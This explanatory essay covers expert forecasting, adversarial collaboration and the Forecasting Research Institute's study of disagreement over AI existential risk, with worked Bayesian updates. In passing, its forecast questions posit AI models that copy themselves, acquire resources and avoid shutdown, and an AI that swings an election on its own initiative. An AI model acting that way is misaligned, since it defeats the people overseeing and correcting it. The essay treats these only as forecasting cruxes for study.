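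Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, describe how hedgehogs can be useful to people who buy forecasts. Tschoegl had spent six years in Tokyo producing economic forecasts for a Swiss bank, and his clients, who were fund managers, wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. He suggests that they in effect followed a rule of thumb of consulting four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, then calculating the mean and the spread. A hedgehog who moves toward the consensus is no use for this purpose, because the foxes already provide the consensus view.

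On this view, even a hedgehog's stubbornness has some value. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite experiments in which people who argued for what they sincerely believed were better at getting others to consider opposing ideas than people assigned to play devil's advocate. A forecaster who says "I don't think this is really likely, but you should think about it" gets ignored. If hedgehogs have to believe their forecasts to be heard, and their role involves often being wrong, it isn't surprising that they explain their errors away.

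This is a decent argument for keeping hedgehogs around, but it doesn't show that their confidence is justified. The fund manager benefits from hearing two sincere extremists because the manager is less confident in each view than the person who holds it. Each hedgehog still updated less than their own numbers required, and someone who hears from only one hedgehog has no opposite error to cancel that hedgehog's error.

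## Reputational bets in forecasts about AI

The experts in chapter 4 placed their bets without quite knowing it and chose their defenses after seeing the outcome. Tetlock and colleagues want rivals to settle both the bets and the defenses before the outcome is known. They propose an adversarial collaboration, an idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which people who disagree design a study together to test their competing predictions.

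Before the study, each side learns to restate the other's arguments to the other's satisfaction. Both sides also agree to limit the defenses they will use against unwelcome results. Each side then openly places its reputational bets by stating its priors and how likely each possible result would be if its view were right.

One of the paper's examples is about whether experts have any skill at forecasting politics more than 25 years ahead. People who doubt that they do might give a 10% chance that a study will find a sizeable advantage for experts, while people who believe they do might give 50%. A doubter who starts out 80% confident should become 44% confident if the study finds the advantage and 88% confident if it doesn't.

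Reviewers would enforce the rules with a "Lakatosian scorecard". It is named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists protect a hard core of assumptions with a belt of secondary hypotheses, which they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos thought such adjustments were healthy if they led to new discoveries rather than only explaining away the failure. The reviewers would therefore grade people separately on "threat deflection", or how forcefully they dismiss bad news, and "generativity", or how actively they turn their excuses into new predictions. Someone who breaks a bet could still get a respectable grade by offering a reason that others can test.

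In the paper's data, specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast better than other people, but specialists in borders and secession did not. A believer in expertise might reply that the science of borders is less developed. This reply deflects a threat to the belief, but the believer also earns credit for generativity by predicting which other fields will show the same weakness. Tetlock and colleagues admit that reviewers will disagree about such grades, and they expect only the extreme cases to stand out.

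There is a little evidence on whether people who take part in adversarial collaborations change their minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34% said they had updated, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. All the projects had finished or nearly finished, and nobody compared the scholars' answers with numbers they had given beforehand.

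### The collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, ran an adversarial collaboration about AI in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal article followed in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. It found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

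For eight weeks the participants read, argued on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Over that time, the skeptics' median forecast of the chance of a catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a final survey, each side summarized the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side used.

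The institute had already seen this happen in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although both had incentives to share persuasive arguments. Critics suggested the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, which is partly why the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time.

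An expert breaks a reputational bet only by failing to update on outcomes. Nobody in either project had promised to move by any amount on hearing a good argument, so neither result is a failure of the kind Tetlock measured in chapter 4. A skeptic who stays at 0.1% after 80 hours of discussion may be stubborn, or may have listened carefully and found the arguments weak.

### What they said would change their minds

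The participants placed bets of that sort. With the researchers, they came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", mostly events that might happen by 2030 and would change their estimates of the risk. For the most promising ones, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each person's estimate of the risk if the event did not happen.

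Unlike Tetlock's experts, the AI forecasters directly stated their promised posteriors, at least for the case where the event happens. This makes those posteriors harder to disown.

For both camps, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics' question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030, and the concerned group's was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say they had halved their estimates. Of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven said it would make no difference to them.

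Rosenberg and colleagues think people treat a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign that convincing evidence has turned up. This is sensible for any one person, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to update, none of them will update first.

The camps also differed about which outside events mattered. The skeptics would learn most from progress in technologies that could kill everyone, and from an AI swinging a democratic election on its own initiative. The concerned group gave more weight to a war between major powers and to tests for dangerous abilities in AI models.

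### One bet from each camp

One of those tests produced the question that Rosenberg and colleagues expect to narrow the disagreement most. The question is whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group will conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. The table shows the answers of Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases). The last three rows follow from their answers by Bayes' theorem, with "AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100" as the theory at stake.

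| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Chance that METR reports these abilities | 15% | 31.5% |
| Risk if METR does | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% |
| Chance of the report if a catastrophe is coming | 16.5% | 42% |
| Chance of the report if no catastrophe is coming | 15% | 28% |
| Likelihood ratio if METR reports them | 1.1 | 1.5 |

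Blake thinks METR is almost as likely to find these abilities in a world that turns out fine as in one that doesn't, so the finding should hardly change Blake's forecast. Yael has promised to move by 7.6 percentage points.

An interviewer could check whether Yael kept that promise. If Yael made only 19% of the prescribed update, like Tetlock's hedgehogs after a failed forecast, the new estimate would be 24.3% instead of 30.5%. Blake's would be 0.204% instead of 0.22%, and no interviewer could reliably tell those apart. Blake isn't typical, though. The median skeptic promised a tenfold rise, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave METR only a 1% chance of finding such abilities.

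Blake and Yael could both update exactly as they promised until 2030 and still disagree about as much as they do now. If METR reports the abilities, the gap between their forecasts would grow from 22.7 points to about 30, because Yael would move much further than Blake. If METR doesn't, the gap would shrink to about 19. Weighting the two cases by their likelihood, Rosenberg and colleagues expect the gap to narrow by about 1.2 points, or 5%.

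### The events of 2025 and 2026

Most of the questions run until 2030, but AI appears to have met one condition already. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2030, an AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or a Millennium Prize problem. The median estimate was 20% among skeptics and 10% among concerned participants. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is both a Hilbert problem and a Millennium problem. Understanding AI reported that month, in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.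 Under the project's rules, a panel from Open Philanthropy decides whether the key pieces came from the AI.

By their own estimates, neither group should change its mind much. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 20% if an AI solved such a problem and about 24% if none did. The skeptics' median was 0.12% if an AI solved one and 0.10% if none did. A skeptic who barely changes their estimate after the proof may therefore be updating as much as they said they would.

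The skeptics and the concerned participants mostly agreed that AI would become very capable. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed more about how soon such systems would have real power over the world, whether the systems would have goals that led them to kill people, and how well society would respond.

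Still, this doesn't fully excuse the skeptics. Participants spent at most about ten minutes on the mathematics question, which covered any solution by 2030, even one just before the deadline. Some skeptics also based their low estimates on timing. James, another alias, said that their view "would be substantially different" for the 22nd century or later, because advanced AI would take a long time to arrive and longer still to become dangerous. Someone who reasons that way has grounds to raise their estimate when AI progresses sooner than they expected, even if their quick answer about mathematics suggested otherwise.

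The researchers also asked about each event separately, so nobody said how they would react to several surprises at once. Small updates can add up, so a forecaster who dismisses every event as too small to matter can ignore any amount of evidence. If ten events happened that were each 1.2 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that wasn't, and were otherwise independent, a forecaster who began at 0.1% should end at about 0.6%. Advances in AI are far from independent, so the right figure would be lower.

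Some mistakes in the 2022 tournament were plainer. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. Both dates were much too late, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores for their systems in July 2025. A year later, Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for theirs, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. According to The You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a check in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated near-term progress, and that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

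These are large failures of accuracy, but how much a superforecaster should raise an estimate of extinction because of them depends on how much more likely such fast progress was if the experts were right about extinction than if they were wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues note that superforecasters and experts often agreed about short-term developments while disagreeing about extinction. When both camps make roughly the same wrong forecast, the outcome is a reason to trust both of them less about timing, but only a weak reason to prefer one camp's view of the risk. The Olympiad result slightly favors the experts because their forecasts were closer.

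### Excuses before and after the fact

James gave five reasons in 2023 why a positive finding from METR probably wouldn't point to disaster. For example, the models might only barely have the abilities, might have them without using them in the wild, and might alarm people into working harder on safety. These reasons would sound like the belief-system defenses of Tetlock's experts if James had first given them after such a finding, but because they came beforehand, they are a legitimate part of the bet and can justify promising only a small update. They also expose James to some risk, because at least two of them would no longer apply if METR found strong versions of these abilities in a system already at large.

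On the concerned side, a participant with the alias Zoe said that a positive finding would make them slightly *less* worried, because it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the problem by 2030. That is reasonable, but it implies that Zoe should become slightly more worried if there is no such finding. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 25%, gives the finding a 20% chance and would lower their estimate to 20% if it came must raise it to 26.25% if it doesn't. Expecting to be less worried after either result, or more worried after either, violates the rules of probability, whatever METR publishes.

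In the project's clearest mismatch between promised and actual updating, some participants updated more than they had promised, the opposite of Tetlock's main finding. In their more careful forecasts, the median concerned participant put the risk at 18% if the US government adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030, and at about 28% if it didn't. During the eight-week study, three concerned participants lowered their estimates, from 60% to 30%, from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. They cited the growing willingness of governments and the public to take AI risk seriously.

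None of them was waiting for five policies. The one who halved their estimate did so partly because the public mood had shifted and a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that this seems inconsistent, because concerned forecasters often expected policy to change their estimates only a little. Those forecasters may have expected little change because a government that passes strict rules by 2030 may be reacting to alarming events. The participants who updated still moved toward the rival camp and said so plainly. One explained that the response had exceeded their "(fairly high) expectations".

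The promises sometimes changed when participants spent longer on them. One question described two disasters caused by AI, the second much larger than the first. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the existential risk after such disasters was 37%. When they spent about an hour, it was 17%, lower than the 25% they had started with. Their quick answers therefore implied that the disasters would make them more worried, and their slower answers implied the opposite. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

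### How AI forecasts differ from political ones

Tetlock's experts usually learned within five years whether they had been right, while the AI forecasters were estimating a risk over the period to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues say there is no evidence that anyone can forecast technological change well over such long periods. Most superforecasters earned that title by forecasting questions that were settled within a year or two. An interviewer in 2030 could check whether the participants had kept their promises about METR, but could not tell whether those promises had been wise.

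The two camps may also have different events in mind when they answer the same question. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, a concerned forecaster might picture a system holding out against a powerful government, while a skeptic might picture a laboratory demonstration that barely meets the definition. If what happens falls somewhere in between, both can sincerely say it isn't what they bet on. Tighter definitions would reduce the problem, but Rosenberg and colleagues doubt they would eliminate it.

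Some people reject single probabilities for AI risk altogether. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. Suppose someone knows that one face of a die has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. A forecaster who treats AI the same way might put the risk between 5% and 40%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would move that range to between 7% and 50%. A range may be a more honest answer than a single figure such as 22.9%, but almost any later estimate would be compatible with it, so the forecaster has hardly made a reputational bet.

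Neither camp clearly fits Tetlock's description of hedgehogs. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, and the skeptics distrusted such arguments, much as Tetlock's foxes distrust grand theories. But the skeptics also relied on a big idea, that the world usually changes slowly, and members of both camps disagreed among themselves about what many of the events would mean. The researchers noticed that skeptics answered emails and met deadlines more reliably, which is some evidence that they were more conscientious, but not that they were foxes.
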